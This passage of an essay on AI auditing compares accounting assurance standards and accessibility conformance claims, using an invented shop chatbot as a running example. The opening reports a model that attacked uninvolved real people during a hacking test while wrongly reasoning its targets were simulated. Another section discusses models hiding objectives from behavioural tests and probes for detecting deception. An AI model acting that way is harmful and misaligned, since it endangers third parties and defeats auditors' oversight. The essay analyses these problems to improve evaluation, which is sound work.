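Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's own testing, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the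 model reasons that the scene is simulated.

This makes a failed test more informative than a clean one. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. At the shop, a sample of real conversations would soon turn up the wrong closing time, because customers ask about it every day. The sample would reveal the unsafe product advice only after a customer had received it.

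### Hidden objectives

Some verdicts may be impossible to support with any behavioural test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, note that laws and guidelines call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, isn't on the way to escaping control and has only limited catastrophic capabilities. Auditors mostly gather that evidence by watching what the model does. But a model that conceals an objective throughout the test leaves the same record as a model without one, so the record can't establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias and for the presence of a capability, but not for the absence of hidden objectives or deception.

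The central step is sound for a model that conceals perfectly, because models with and without a hidden objective would then both be certain to pass. If an auditor initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, it should still be 10% after 1,000 clean tests. But if a model with a hidden objective would slip once in 1,000 tests on average, it would pass all of them only about 37% of the time, and the auditor's estimate should fall to about 4%. Clean tests are therefore evidence against a hidden objective that the model would conceal imperfectly, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model could conceal it, which a clean record can't establish.

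Their distinction between claims is less secure. They list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the things behaviour can't establish, yet elsewhere they name bounded capabilities as the area where behavioural tests do best. Writing a working cyberattack shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have had poor instructions or held back, as the spread in the three safety institutes' scores for the same model suggests. An upper limit on a capability is a claim that something is absent, so it has the same weakness as a claim about hidden objectives. Bias tests can also mislead, since a model that recognises one could answer more carefully than usual. Behavioural evidence may be good enough for these claims when a mistake would do limited harm and the model has no apparent reason to conceal anything, but that depends on the situation rather than the type of claim.

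One objection is that aviation and medicine manage with tests and a structured safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers in those fields know comparatively well how their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use. Another objection is that a company can contain a model without knowing its objectives, for example by checking its actions before they take effect. They reply that this limits the risk only while the containment holds, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. That is a fair reading of the law, but a shop can be satisfied with a chatbot that cannot issue refunds, whatever its objectives.

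Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier used to detect a property, such as deception, from the numbers a model computes as it runs. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also argues for access to model internals, because tests that look only at answers are weaker when models can recognise that they are being tested.

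Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on deception they already know about, and an unknown objective might not look the same inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu regard this sort of doubt as the strongest objection to their proposal. They suggest combining probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to see which ones a behaviour depends on, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores before the test, and the verifier would publish the result even if the evidence failed to reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, among other things, evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

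Their claim about what governments demand has weaker support than their claim about tests, because they compared 21 legal and policy documents but checked only four against the original texts. This doesn't affect the argument about concealment. If a client asks an auditor to certify that a model has no hidden objectives, and the auditor has only observed the model's behaviour, the auditor should answer that the evidence has not demonstrated it. The ISO/IEC definition of a decision allows that answer.

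### The case for a verdict

Auditors who avoid these difficulties by reporting only 12 failures in 1,000 leave the choice of decision rule to the person least likely to notice it. A purchasing manager who receives only that finding still has to choose a chatbot, and will probably see that 1.2% is less than 2% and sign the contract. The manager would then be applying the first decision rule in the table, which has no guard band, and may not know that there are others.

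The auditor may also know things that the record doesn't show. An auditor who has read 1,000 answers and talked to the provider's engineers may have noticed that nearly all the failures came from one outdated price list, or that the engineers couldn't explain how they test updates. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to reduce what auditors learn from people to a count, and a verdict is one way to pass it on.

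Signing a verdict also gives the auditor a reason to be careful. Locherer and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" when nobody can answer for a dangerous outcome of an AI system, and a "liability gap" when it's hard to attach legal consequences to those responsible. If an auditor signs "meets the requirement" after careless work, the buyer knows whom to blame. Accountants have long faced this pressure when signing their opinions.

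The signature is worth less if a careless auditor faces no consequences, and a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own. The buyer needs a contract, a professional body or a law that penalizes carelessness. Fear of penalties can also make auditors over-cautious. They might refuse to examine unusual systems, or qualify the verdict so heavily that it helps the purchasing manager no more than the raw count does.

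The case for verdicts is therefore strong for a claim like the 2% limit, where someone can state a requirement and a rule. It's much weaker for "safe to use in customer service", because that claim also covers harms nobody tested for and implies that a level of risk is acceptable, which the auditor has no special authority to decide. Readers would find a safety verdict the most useful, but that doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

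### Who should make the decision

If auditors shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable, the buyer is an obvious candidate. The shop knows what its customers ask and what a wrong refund costs. But while the shop loses money when the chatbot invents refund terms, a customer gets hurt when the chatbot approves a recalled heater, so a buyer weighing only its own losses could set a limit that endangers customers. Small buyers may also lack anyone who can choose between the rules in the table.

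A regulator can consider customers' interests and apply the same limit to every shop. It needs legal authority and enough staff to review the evidence, and a limit designed for heaters may suit a bookshop badly. Those affected may still have little say. In the draft guide, ISO defines an appeal as a provider's request to reconsider a decision, so the customer with the heater can complain and expect a response but cannot appeal.

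European rules for machinery divide the work further. Locherer and colleagues explain that, from 20 January 2027, a safety component that uses machine learning will need assessment by a notified body. On one route, that body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer vouches that production continues to match the sample and issues the declaration of conformity, so each party answers for something it can check. If hosted chatbots were handled similarly, the auditor would vouch for the configuration tested on 3 March, and the provider would vouch that customers still get that configuration.

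Competent outside bodies may be hard to find. Locherer and colleagues relay a warning that notified bodies for AI in safety components may be scarce, and report that the field lacks systematic assessment methods that those bodies accept. An outside body that can only accept or reject a finished report is also limited by the tester's choices. For example, it can't find out what would have happened with prompts in Spanish if the tester didn't try them. It needs the power to send the work back and people who know when to do so.

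Evaluation and decision can be separated more cheaply within one organisation. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires the certification decision to come from someone who took no part in the evaluation. A colleague who didn't spend a week with the provider's engineers may be more willing to reject the chatbot. But the same firm pays both colleagues, and if the provider pays that firm, the separation doesn't reduce the financial pressure.

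Who decides matters less when somebody has fixed the rule in advance. If the buyer writes the 2% limit, the test set and the one-sided 95% rule into the contract, an auditor who finds 12 failures can report that the chatbot meets the requirement under that rule. The buyer has accepted the risk, and the auditor is responsible for the test. A critic who prefers the two-sided rule can work out from the report that the chatbot would have failed it.

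## Findings and opinions in accounting

Accountants use the term *agreed-upon procedures* for work in which an auditor runs a test the buyer has chosen, applies a rule the buyer has accepted and reports the result. They also sell two grades of opinion, which take different amounts of work. Professional standards require different wording for all three, so an experienced reader can tell from a sentence or two what the accountant is vouching for.

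### Findings without an opinion

Many of these standards come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, defines findings as "the factual results of agreed-upon procedures performed" and excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations. The procedures can also cover non-financial subjects, and the standard's examples include airline passenger numbers, greenhouse gas emissions and the destruction of counterfeit goods.

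The client has to acknowledge that the procedures suit its purpose. The accountant then carries them out and states in the report that he or she makes no claim about whether they were appropriate. But an accountant who knows that the procedures are wrong for the purpose, for instance because someone picked them to sway the report's readers, must refuse the job.

One of the standard's model reports deals with a company's purchasing. The accountant obtains a list of 125 contracts, identifies 37 worth more than $25,000, and checks whether each drew bids from at least three approved contractors. All but one did. The report describes the exception, a $65,000 contract, and attributes to management the explanation that there was an emergency. The accountant doesn't comment on whether one exception in 37 is serious.

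The standard also warns against words that could make a finding sound like an opinion, such as "we certify" and "we verify". "Significant" is risky because readers interpret it differently, and "test" and "evaluate" are too vague unless the accountant explains what the work involved. In an AI audit, the sentence "the auditor evaluated the model for safety" would need rewriting.

The chatbot result might look like this:

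> We agreed with the buyer to send the chatbot the 1,000 text-only prompts in version 2.1 of the test set, once each. Two people would check every answer that the automated grader flagged and count the failures under that version's scoring rules. We would then calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate and compare it with 2%. We sent the prompts on 3 March 2026. The grader flagged 17 answers, and two people confirmed 12 of them as failures. We found that the upper bound is 1.91%, which is below 2%. We express no opinion on whether the chatbot meets the buyer's requirement.

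The comparison with 2% can stay in the finding because, under the standard, the client and the accountant can agree on numerical thresholds in advance. In the purchasing example, one version of the report allows a difference of $100 between the agreed price and the amount paid. The accountant can compare a result with the 2% limit without endorsing that limit or the choice of prompts.

The IAASB expects different accountants who perform the same procedures to get equivalent results, which is harder to achieve with a chatbot. Two accountants can count the same 37 contracts, but two auditors who send the same 1,000 prompts may not both get 12 failures. An AI auditor could come closest to the accounting definition by limiting the finding to the saved answers and using precise scoring rules. "Gives a closing time that differs from the shop's published hours" is precise enough. "Gives unsafe advice"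 probably isn't, but "recommends a product on the official recall list" would be.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An accountant giving an opinion must decide what evidence is enough. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), or ISAE 3000, covers opinions on subjects other than past financial results. *Reasonable assurance* requires the accountant to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level". *Limited assurance* allows a higher risk, but the work must still increase readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level, so both depend on professional judgement.

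A reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with a given law. A limited-assurance conclusion is that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity hasn't complied. A limited-assurance report must also disclose that its level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance report.

For limited assurance, an accountant may examine fewer items and rely more on questioning staff. For reasonable assurance, the accountant also has to understand the company's internal controls and, in some cases, test whether they work. Even for limited assurance, an accountant who finds a possible serious error has to keep investigating until it's clear either that there probably isn't one or that there is.

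Suppose the buyer's requirement is a failure rate of at most 2% on questions like those in version 2.1, judged by the one-sided rule. The two conclusions might read:

> **Limited assurance:** Based on the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the chatbot in use on 3 March 2026 failed to meet the buyer's requirement in any material respect.
>
> **Reasonable assurance:** In our opinion, the chatbot in use on 3 March 2026 met the buyer's requirement in all material respects.

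The 12 failures alone can't support the second statement. The two human graders read only 100 of the 983 answers that the automated grader had passed. They found no failures, but if 27 of the 983 were failures, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in 20. One missed failure would bring the count to 13, and the chatbot would fail the one-sided rule. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor would therefore have to read nearly all the remaining answers and check that the trial shop ran the same configuration as the real one.

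Before accepting the work, the accountant must also check that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers can see them. The 2% requirement could meet these conditions if the scoring rules were public, but "safe to use in customer service" could not, because nobody has listed the harms it covers or said how to measure them.

ISAE 3000 also gives accountants ways to report bad news, while the ISO/IEC vocabulary has none for attestations. In a qualified conclusion, the accountant approves the subject "except for" a stated problem. An adverse conclusion is negative, and a disclaimer means the accountant couldn't get enough evidence to conclude anything. If the provider wouldn't confirm what ran in the trial shop, the auditor could publish a disclaimer instead of quietly withholding a certificate.

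The standard allows findings and a conclusion in the same report if the accountant clearly separates them. The wording must also show that the findings aren't meant to detract from the conclusion. This requirement stops an accountant from giving a clean opinion and then hinting at doubts, but it can also make a finding easier to dismiss. A buyer who reads about the one piece of unsafe advice would also read that it doesn't qualify the opinion.

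### A date, a period and the future

A company's balance sheet lists what it owned and owed at the end of a particular day, while its income statement covers a period, usually a year. Neither covers what happens afterward. The IAASB applies the same limit to opinions about processes. An accountant can conclude that a process worked during the period examined, but not that it will continue to work. These conclusions have no equivalent of the one-year validity of the chatbot's certificate.

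An accountant can't date a report before obtaining the evidence for its conclusion, and must consider relevant events between the end of the period it covers and the report's date. After that date, the accountant has no duty to keep looking, but must respond to a newly discovered fact that might have changed the report if it had been known in time.

Suppose the auditor tests the chatbot on 3 March and dates the report 10 March. If the provider replaces the model on 6 March, the auditor has to consider whether the report still makes sense. If the auditor discovers in April that the grader skipped 50 answers, the report may need correcting, because the mistake already existed in March. But if the provider replaces the model in April, the report's conclusion is still true of the chatbot tested in March, though less useful.

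Technology companies often show customers a *SOC 2* report, which gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. A control is a routine safeguard, such as requiring a second person to approve a software update. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains that a Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically twelve months, and the accountant tests samples from that period.

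The period can be much shorter. The Type 2 report of ATPI (2025), a travel company, covers only the three months from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. Management dated its statement 21 May, so even a customer who read the report that day would have learned nothing about the previous 82 days. The report of ContractPodAI (2024), which sells AI software for managing contracts, covers the year to 30 September 2024, and management signed its statement a week later. Both are Type 2 reports, so a buyer has to check the dates to see how long the period was and how recently it ended.

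A Type 2 report could deal with drift better than a single test does. Suppose the chatbot's provider has to run version 2.1 of the test before every update and block any update that fails. A Type 1 auditor would assess whether that control was well designed on a given day. A Type 2 auditor might sample 15 of the year's 40 updates and find a test record for 14. The buyer would know something about how the provider handled changes throughout the year. But the control would miss faults that don't come from an update, possibly including some of the infrastructure bugs that affected Claude in 2025. A provider could also follow the control perfectly while using a poor test set.

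A SOC 2 report on an AI product may not assess the AI itself. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the possible subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The opinion concerns whether the company's controls gave reasonable assurance that it met its own service commitments and system requirements. A company that never promised accurate answers could therefore get a clean report even if its chatbot invents refund terms.

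### Who may use the report

People who agreed to a procedure know its limits, but other readers may not. An ISRS 4400 report must therefore state its purpose and warn that it may not be suitable for any other. The accountant can also restrict who uses or receives the report, as far as local law allows. The IAASB suggests considering a restriction when other readers are especially likely to misunderstand the findings, or when the report contains confidential information.

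US standards differ on agreed-upon procedures reports. *AT Section 201*, a standard of the PCAOB (the US regulator of listed companies' auditors), makes the parties named in the report responsible for whether the procedures are sufficient, because they know their own needs best. The accountant can't give an opinion or even "negative assurance", a statement that "nothing has come to our attention". But according to the Journal of Accountancy, a separate US standard, SSAE No. 19, now lets accountants issue these reports for general use and requires new disclosures to reduce the risk that readers misunderstand them.

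The public gets less detail from cybersecurity reports than informed customers do. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a Type 2 SOC 2 report contains the accountant's opinion, the tests and their results, but only people who understand the system and its risks may use it. A SOC for Cybersecurity report is suitable for the general public. It must include an opinion but need not list tests and results.

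Leaving a long list of technical tests out of a public report is reasonable if readers only need to know whether a company meets an accepted standard. Leaving out the test results works less well for the chatbot, because another shop may reject the 2% limit and need to know that there were 12 failures to apply its own. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders a summary of an AI audit, which would have the same drawback if it left out the counts.

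Restrictions are also hard to enforce. The cover of a Type 2 report from OneTrust (2025), a software company, prohibits unauthorised distribution, and the next page limits use to people with enough knowledge of the company's services. The report is on OneTrust's own website, which the company may well have authorised, but the notice doesn't prevent people without that knowledge from reading it.

ISAE 3000 has a rule about symbols that may be more practical. An accountant who expresses a conclusion through a symbol must also make the written report readily available, and the IAASB suggests linking the symbol to the report online. A badge on the shop's chat window could likewise link to the record of 3 March, so that customers could at least find the date.

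### Whether readers notice the difference

Accountants have long worried that people expect more from an audit than it provides. Seth and Sankarapu describe the *expectation gap* in financial auditing as the distance between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect. Minutti-Meza's 2021 lecture *The art of conversation* describes a related information gap between what users want to know and what the audit report contains. Posner, summarising a study of British audit reports, notes earlier evidence that users have some difficulty understanding such reports.

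Careful wording helps only if readers notice it, and researchers can test this by changing only the report. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, varied whether people saw a limited-assurance or a reasonable-assurance report, and whether it included sentences contrasting the two levels. They also measured how much each participant already knew about assurance. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, ran an experiment with nonprofessional investors, using companies' social responsibility reports. Before settling on a template, AI auditors could run a similar test by showing each purchasing manager one of the three chatbot statements and asking how many failures they would expect next month.

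Regulators tried to reduce the information gap by making auditors disclose more. Under the traditional audit report, most listed companies received a standard clean opinion, so readers couldn't tell whether a company had passed easily or barely. *The art of conversation* compares this to a vehicle emissions test that shows only whether a car passed, when some owners also want to know how their car compares with others.

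From 2013, Britain required auditors of certain large listed companies to describe the most important risks of error in the accounts and how they had dealt with them. Later international rules used the term *key audit matters* for these risks, and nearly 70 other jurisdictions adopted similar requirements. Of the 31 respondents to a British consultation in early 2013, 58% expected users to become better at judging audit quality, and 52% warned that the descriptions could become boilerplate.

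Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor’s report in the United Kingdom*, examined the four years around the change. They compared companies that moved to the expanded report with companies that kept the old one, which helps separate the reform's effect from events that affected the whole market. They found no evidence of a significant change in audit fees or in how investors reacted when the reports came out.

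Other researchers found benefits. Reid's dissertation, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors*, reports that information asymmetry, the gap between what some investors know and what others know, fell significantly after the British reform. It fell more at companies that investors had known less about beforehand. But Britain changed audit committees' reports at the same time, so the fall can't be credited to the auditors' reports alone.

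Disclosure may also influence the people who prepare the accounts. Compliance Week describes research in which British companies reported fewer abnormal accruals after the reform. Accruals are income or costs that a company records before money changes hands, and unusual ones can signal manipulated profits. Companies also became less likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and audit costs didn't rise significantly. One suggested explanation is that auditors gained leverage over managers because they could now describe problems publicly. This study also covers the combined changes to auditors' and audit committees' reports.

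*The art of conversation* concludes that expanded audit reports can inform people in laboratory experiments, but that data from real markets don't consistently show that the reports give investors new information or improve audits. One likely reason is that companies usually disclose the same issues elsewhere in their annual reports. Auditors also have little to gain from volunteering more, since it doesn't directly raise their pay and could lead to lawsuits or disputes with the client.

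In its report on the 2016 accounts of the British contractor Carillion, KPMG listed three key audit matters, including revenue from contracts and the value of goodwill from acquisitions. Alleged irregularities later appeared in these areas, and Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed the following year. KPMG had pointed to the right parts of the accounts, but Minutti-Meza thinks its wording was unlikely to make investors question the company's estimates.

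These results suggest that adding details to an AI verdict may not inform its readers, but they don't show that test results would be equally uninformative. A key audit matter identifies a difficult area and describes the auditor's response, often without indicating how close the company came to failing. The chatbot record gives the buyer a count and the answers behind it, which an annual report doesn't provide. Carillion's investors might have benefited from similar information, such as a range of plausible values for the company's contracts.

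### What AI auditors can borrow

A financial auditor usually compares accounts with established accounting rules. The auditor needs a licence, clients can sue over negligent work, and inspectors check audits of listed companies in countries such as the United States. AI auditing has few comparable arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI and a body modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke accreditation. Such institutions have the power to investigate bad audits but don't always prevent them, as the Carillion case shows.

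"Reasonable assurance" is a risky phrase for AI auditors to copy from accounting. Accountants can give it a fairly stable meaning, even without a fixed percentage, because they share training, criteria and inspectors. One AI auditor might use it after sending 100 prompts and another after sending 100,000, with nobody to object. The phrase works better when a law or contract requires this level of assurance, as EU law already does for audit opinions on very large online platforms.

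Brundage and colleagues have proposed four *AI Assurance Levels*, which also depend on how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level is the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. These levels don't correspond to limited and reasonable assurance, so an AI audit report should make clear which scale it uses.

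Accounting's approach to independence also needs adapting. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. That test doesn't detect AI graders that make the same mistakes. Like related prompts, such graders add little to one another. Ten graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. An auditor with no financial ties to the provider could therefore get ten confirmations that together are only weak evidence.

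For agreed-upon procedures, the international ethics code requires objectivity but not independence. The accountant has to disclose in the report whether any independence requirement applied. An AI auditor who works for the provider could at least make the same disclosure, and then report findings that somebody else can check.

Accounting firms that audit AI will often need outside technical experts. Under both standards, the accountant has to evaluate an expert's competence and objectivity and remains responsible for the report. For example, a firm that hires a machine-learning specialist to test the chatbot is still responsible for the report if the specialist marks the answers badly. IAASB (2026) has amended the provisions on outside experts for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

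Other lessons don't depend on a licensed profession. An AI auditor can reserve certain words for opinions, get the client to acknowledge in writing that it chose the test, and distinguish a mistake in an old report from a later change in the system. PCAOB's *AT Section 101* prohibits other professional reports from looking like formal assurance reports, and AI consultants could follow the same rule. Non-accountants can use ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the profession's. But the IAASB warns that claiming to have worked "by reference to" the standard may mislead readers.

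Under accountants' conventions, the auditor could give an opinion on whether the chatbot met the 2% requirement as of 3 March 2026, if the evidence supported it. The certificate could not use the word "safe" unless someone defined it. It also could not have an expiry date of 2 March 2027, because no accountant would give an opinion on the chatbot's future behavior.

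## Dated conformance claims in accessibility audits

Accessibility auditors check whether people with disabilities can use a website or app, usually by testing it against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Like accountants, they date their verdicts, but a website can change many times between the test and the report.

### What a conformance claim states

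According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, WCAG 2.2 has 13 guidelines, each with testable *success criteria* at Levels A, AA and AAA. One Level A criterion requires captions on recorded video, and one Level AA criterion sets a minimum contrast between text and its background. A page conforms at Level AA only if it meets every Level A and AA criterion, so a page with one uncaptioned recorded video normally fails.

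Nobody has to publish a conformance claim. A site owner who does must give the date, the title, version and web address of the guidelines, the level, the pages covered, and the technologies they rely on. With the web address left out, a claim by the invented shop might read:

> On 10 March 2026, all 40 pages of the shop's website conformed to Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2 at Level AA. The pages rely on HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

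A dated conformance claim is a verdict, because readers have to trust somebody's judgement that every page it covers meets every criterion. It has no expiry date, but it doesn't guarantee that the pages will still conform after the date of the claim. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *What to Know Before Writing a WCAG Conformance Claim* suggests declaring that a page was found to conform on a certain date, rather than that it conforms.

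The version number doesn't quite identify the text of the standard. W3C published version 2.2 in October 2023 and updated it in December 2024 without changing the number. Each edition has a permanent, dated web address, but owners usually cite the undated one, which leads to the latest edition, just as an undated model name leads to the latest model. This matters little because new versions add criteria and keep the old ones, except for one that version 2.2 made obsolete. A site that conforms to version 2.2 therefore also conforms to 2.0 and 2.1. There is no such guarantee for a chatbot benchmark if a new version also changes the prompts or the grader.

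### From scope to report

WCAG defines conformance page by page and doesn't explain how to examine a site with thousands of pages. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), a guidance note, sets out a five-step method. The Dutch government collects conformance reports on thousands of public websites and apps, and almost all of them follow WCAG-EM. Evaluators elsewhere use it less.

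The evaluator begins by agreeing the scope with whoever commissioned the work. They also choose the conformance level and the browsers and assistive technologies, such as screen readers, that the site should work with. The scope can be a whole site or a distinct area of it, but the evaluator can't leave out awkward parts, such as a payment form supplied by another company.

In the second step, the evaluator explores the site and notes its common pages, essential functions, types of content and technologies. In the third, the evaluator chooses a *structured sample* that covers all of these, then adds randomly chosen pages equal to 10% of that sample. If a sampled page belongs to a process such as checkout, the evaluator also includes the other pages in that process.

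The fourth step is to test the pages and compare the two parts of the sample. If the random pages contain new types of content or new problems, the structured sample wasn't representative, and the evaluator has to enlarge it. This is a sensible check, but eight random pages is a small sample. If a problem affects 10% of a site's pages but none in the structured sample, the random sample will miss it about 43% of the time.

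The last step is the report. W3C rules out a conformance claim for an entire website based on a sample alone, because the other pages may contain errors. The shop could make its claim if somebody had checked all 40 pages. A shop with 3,000 pages and a sample of 88 could publish only an *evaluation statement*, and only if every page in the sample met the target. (Partial statements can make exceptions for third-party content and for languages that assistive technologies don't support.)

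An evaluation statement must include much the same information as a conformance claim, plus the browsers and assistive technologies assumed. It must give its date of issue but doesn't have to give the date of testing or the size of the sample, and the commissioner can keep the evaluator's full report confidential. A reader could therefore learn that a large site met Level AA without learning that the evaluator saw only 88 pages.

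The site's owner makes the statement and must commit to keeping it accurate. The evaluator is therefore responsible for the findings, and the owner for the public verdict and any later change that makes it false. The European machinery rules divide responsibility in a similar way. This depends on the owner being honest, though, and a guidance note provides no way to penalise an owner who forgets the commitment.

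W3C also warns that even minor changes during development can make an evaluation obsolete, and that evaluations from that stage should not be used for claims about the finished product. AI developers who publish scores from internal versions of a model would break that rule. For repeat evaluations, W3C suggests replacing about half of the sample and keeping the rest. An auditor returning to the chatbot in June could do the same, sending 500 of the March prompts and 500 new ones. The auditor could use the old prompts to detect changes since March and the new ones to help check whether the provider had fixed only the questions it had already seen.

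### Reports without an overall verdict

Companies that sell software to large organisations often publish an *accessibility conformance report* instead of a conformance claim. Many use the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT) from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. For each criterion, the vendor states whether the product supports it, partially supports it or doesn't support it, or that the criterion doesn't apply, and adds remarks. The report also lists the product, the date and the evaluation methods, but no overall pass or fail.

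Like the breakdown of the chatbot's 12 failures, this format lets buyers apply their own priorities. A radio station with a deaf producer can start with the rows on captions, and a bank with blind customers can start with the rows on screen readers.

A rating of "supports" is still a verdict on one criterion, and it usually comes from the company selling the product. "Partially supports" could describe an app with one unlabelled button or an app where half the buttons have no labels, so a buyer has to rely on the remarks. Unlike a single verdict, row-by-row ratings let a sceptical buyer test the product against one criterion and catch a specific false answer.

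Errors also accumulate when a verdict requires every criterion to pass. WCAG 2.0 has 25 criteria at Level A. Suppose an evaluator wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 3% of the time and these errors are independent. A page that meets all 25 criteria would then pass only about 47% of the time.

### How often evaluators agree

Under WCAG 2.0, a criterion is reliably testable by people if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the result. This is a modest target, because if 80% of evaluators would pass a page on a criterion and 20% would fail it, two evaluators chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time.

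Researchers have found the target of 80% agreement between evaluators hard to reach. For *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper asked 22 experts and 27 students with 14 hours of training to check pages from Facebook, IMDB, Bloomberg and Scientific American against all 61 criteria. Their *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012) reported on 25 experienced evaluators and 27 trained novices, again using four pages. Looking back on their earlier research, Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) write that neither experienced nor novice evaluators can reach 80% agreement.

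In *On the Testability of WCAG 2.0 for Beginners*, Alonso Amo, Fuertes Castro and colleagues (2010) had students evaluate one page against the 25 criteria of Level A, the most basic level. The students reached 80% agreement on only 8 criteria, and on 13 they fell short even of a relaxed threshold of 64%. Two expert instructors who evaluated the same page to establish the correct answers at first agreed on only 13 of the 25 criteria, so the study doesn't show that the students were simply careless.

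*Validity and Reliability of Web Accessibility Guidelines* found that trained evaluators agreed on results only 57% to 61% of the time, and that the criteria they thought difficult were not reliably the ones they disagreed on. Agreement was sometimes surprisingly low even on whether a text description is equivalent to its image, which sounds like a plain question. An AI auditor should therefore measure whether graders agree on a scoring rule before using it, even if the rule looks clear.

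Training does help. In *The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods*, 19 experts and 57 non-experts used a different method, which looks for barriers that particular groups of users would meet, and the non-experts' results were less valid and less reliable. Adding evaluators also made the combined results more diverse, so hiring a second expert may produce a longer list of problems instead of confirming the first expert's findings. A longer list helps an owner repair the site, but it may not settle whether the site conforms.

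In all these studies, the evaluators judged web pages, which don't generate a new answer for each visitor. Their disagreements came largely from how they read the criteria and what they noticed. Discussion might narrow these differences, as it did for the three AI safety institutes that compared their mathematics scores. A blog post also titled *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* suggested this for accessibility but said nobody had yet tested it.

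### Sites that change constantly

A large website may change faster than anyone can evaluate it. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) describes sites that receive hundreds of updates an hour, or even thousands a second. Even at 100 updates an hour, a site would change 16,800 times during a week-long audit. What a visitor sees can also depend on their account, location and browser, so one address may lead to many different pages. The draft notes that no large, complex software has ever been free of bugs, and that owners of such sites have struggled to claim that every page conforms without defects.

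Software can check that an image has a text description, but it can't reliably judge whether the description is right. In W3C's example, a program would accept "red, white, and blue bird" for an image that a person would recognise as the American Airlines logo. When users or other outside parties add material to a site, an evaluator following WCAG-EM has to find out whether the owner monitors that material and repairs it within two business days.

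The 2020 draft lists two authors, both of whom worked for Amazon, which runs this sort of site and would benefit from a more forgiving standard. But the draft also states that failures under the existing rules are likely to be real barriers for people with disabilities, and that its criticism of the conformance model doesn't invalidate the criteria.

Some owners describe their sites as "substantially" conforming, but W3C explains that this phrase has no official definition or required level of conformance. A buyer can't check such a claim any more than they can check a claim that a chatbot is "safe".

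The draft recommends checking the parts from which a site builds its pages. If an owner has fully checked a small number of templates and a library of images with good descriptions, new pages made from them are much less likely to have problems. Engineers can also test each component of the publishing software separately and then together. These checks don't guarantee a site without errors, but they make constant change less risky.

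W3C (2026) is working on a successor, WCAG 3.0, whose September draft still needs several years of work. Under the draft, a site owner chooses a scope, such as a whole site or just the checkout process, and everything testable within it must meet all the *core requirements*. A smaller scope has fewer parts that can change, so the claim is more likely to stay true. However, the owner could choose only the best parts of the site, so the description of the scope is as important to a reader as the claim of conformance.

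The draft adds ways to report the progress of a site that doesn't conform, but it doesn't allow a set number of failures within the scope. In the current proposal, the lowest tier covers requirements whose breach could cause physical harm or unreasonable financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risks. The second tier adds requirements whose breach could stop a person from proceeding. The third, which equals conformance, adds those whose breach only gets in the way. Bronze, silver and gold tiers follow. The working group is also considering a scoring system, so this may change. If the chatbot's test set used similar tiers, the unsafe product advice would fall in the lowest tier and the wrong closing times in a higher one.

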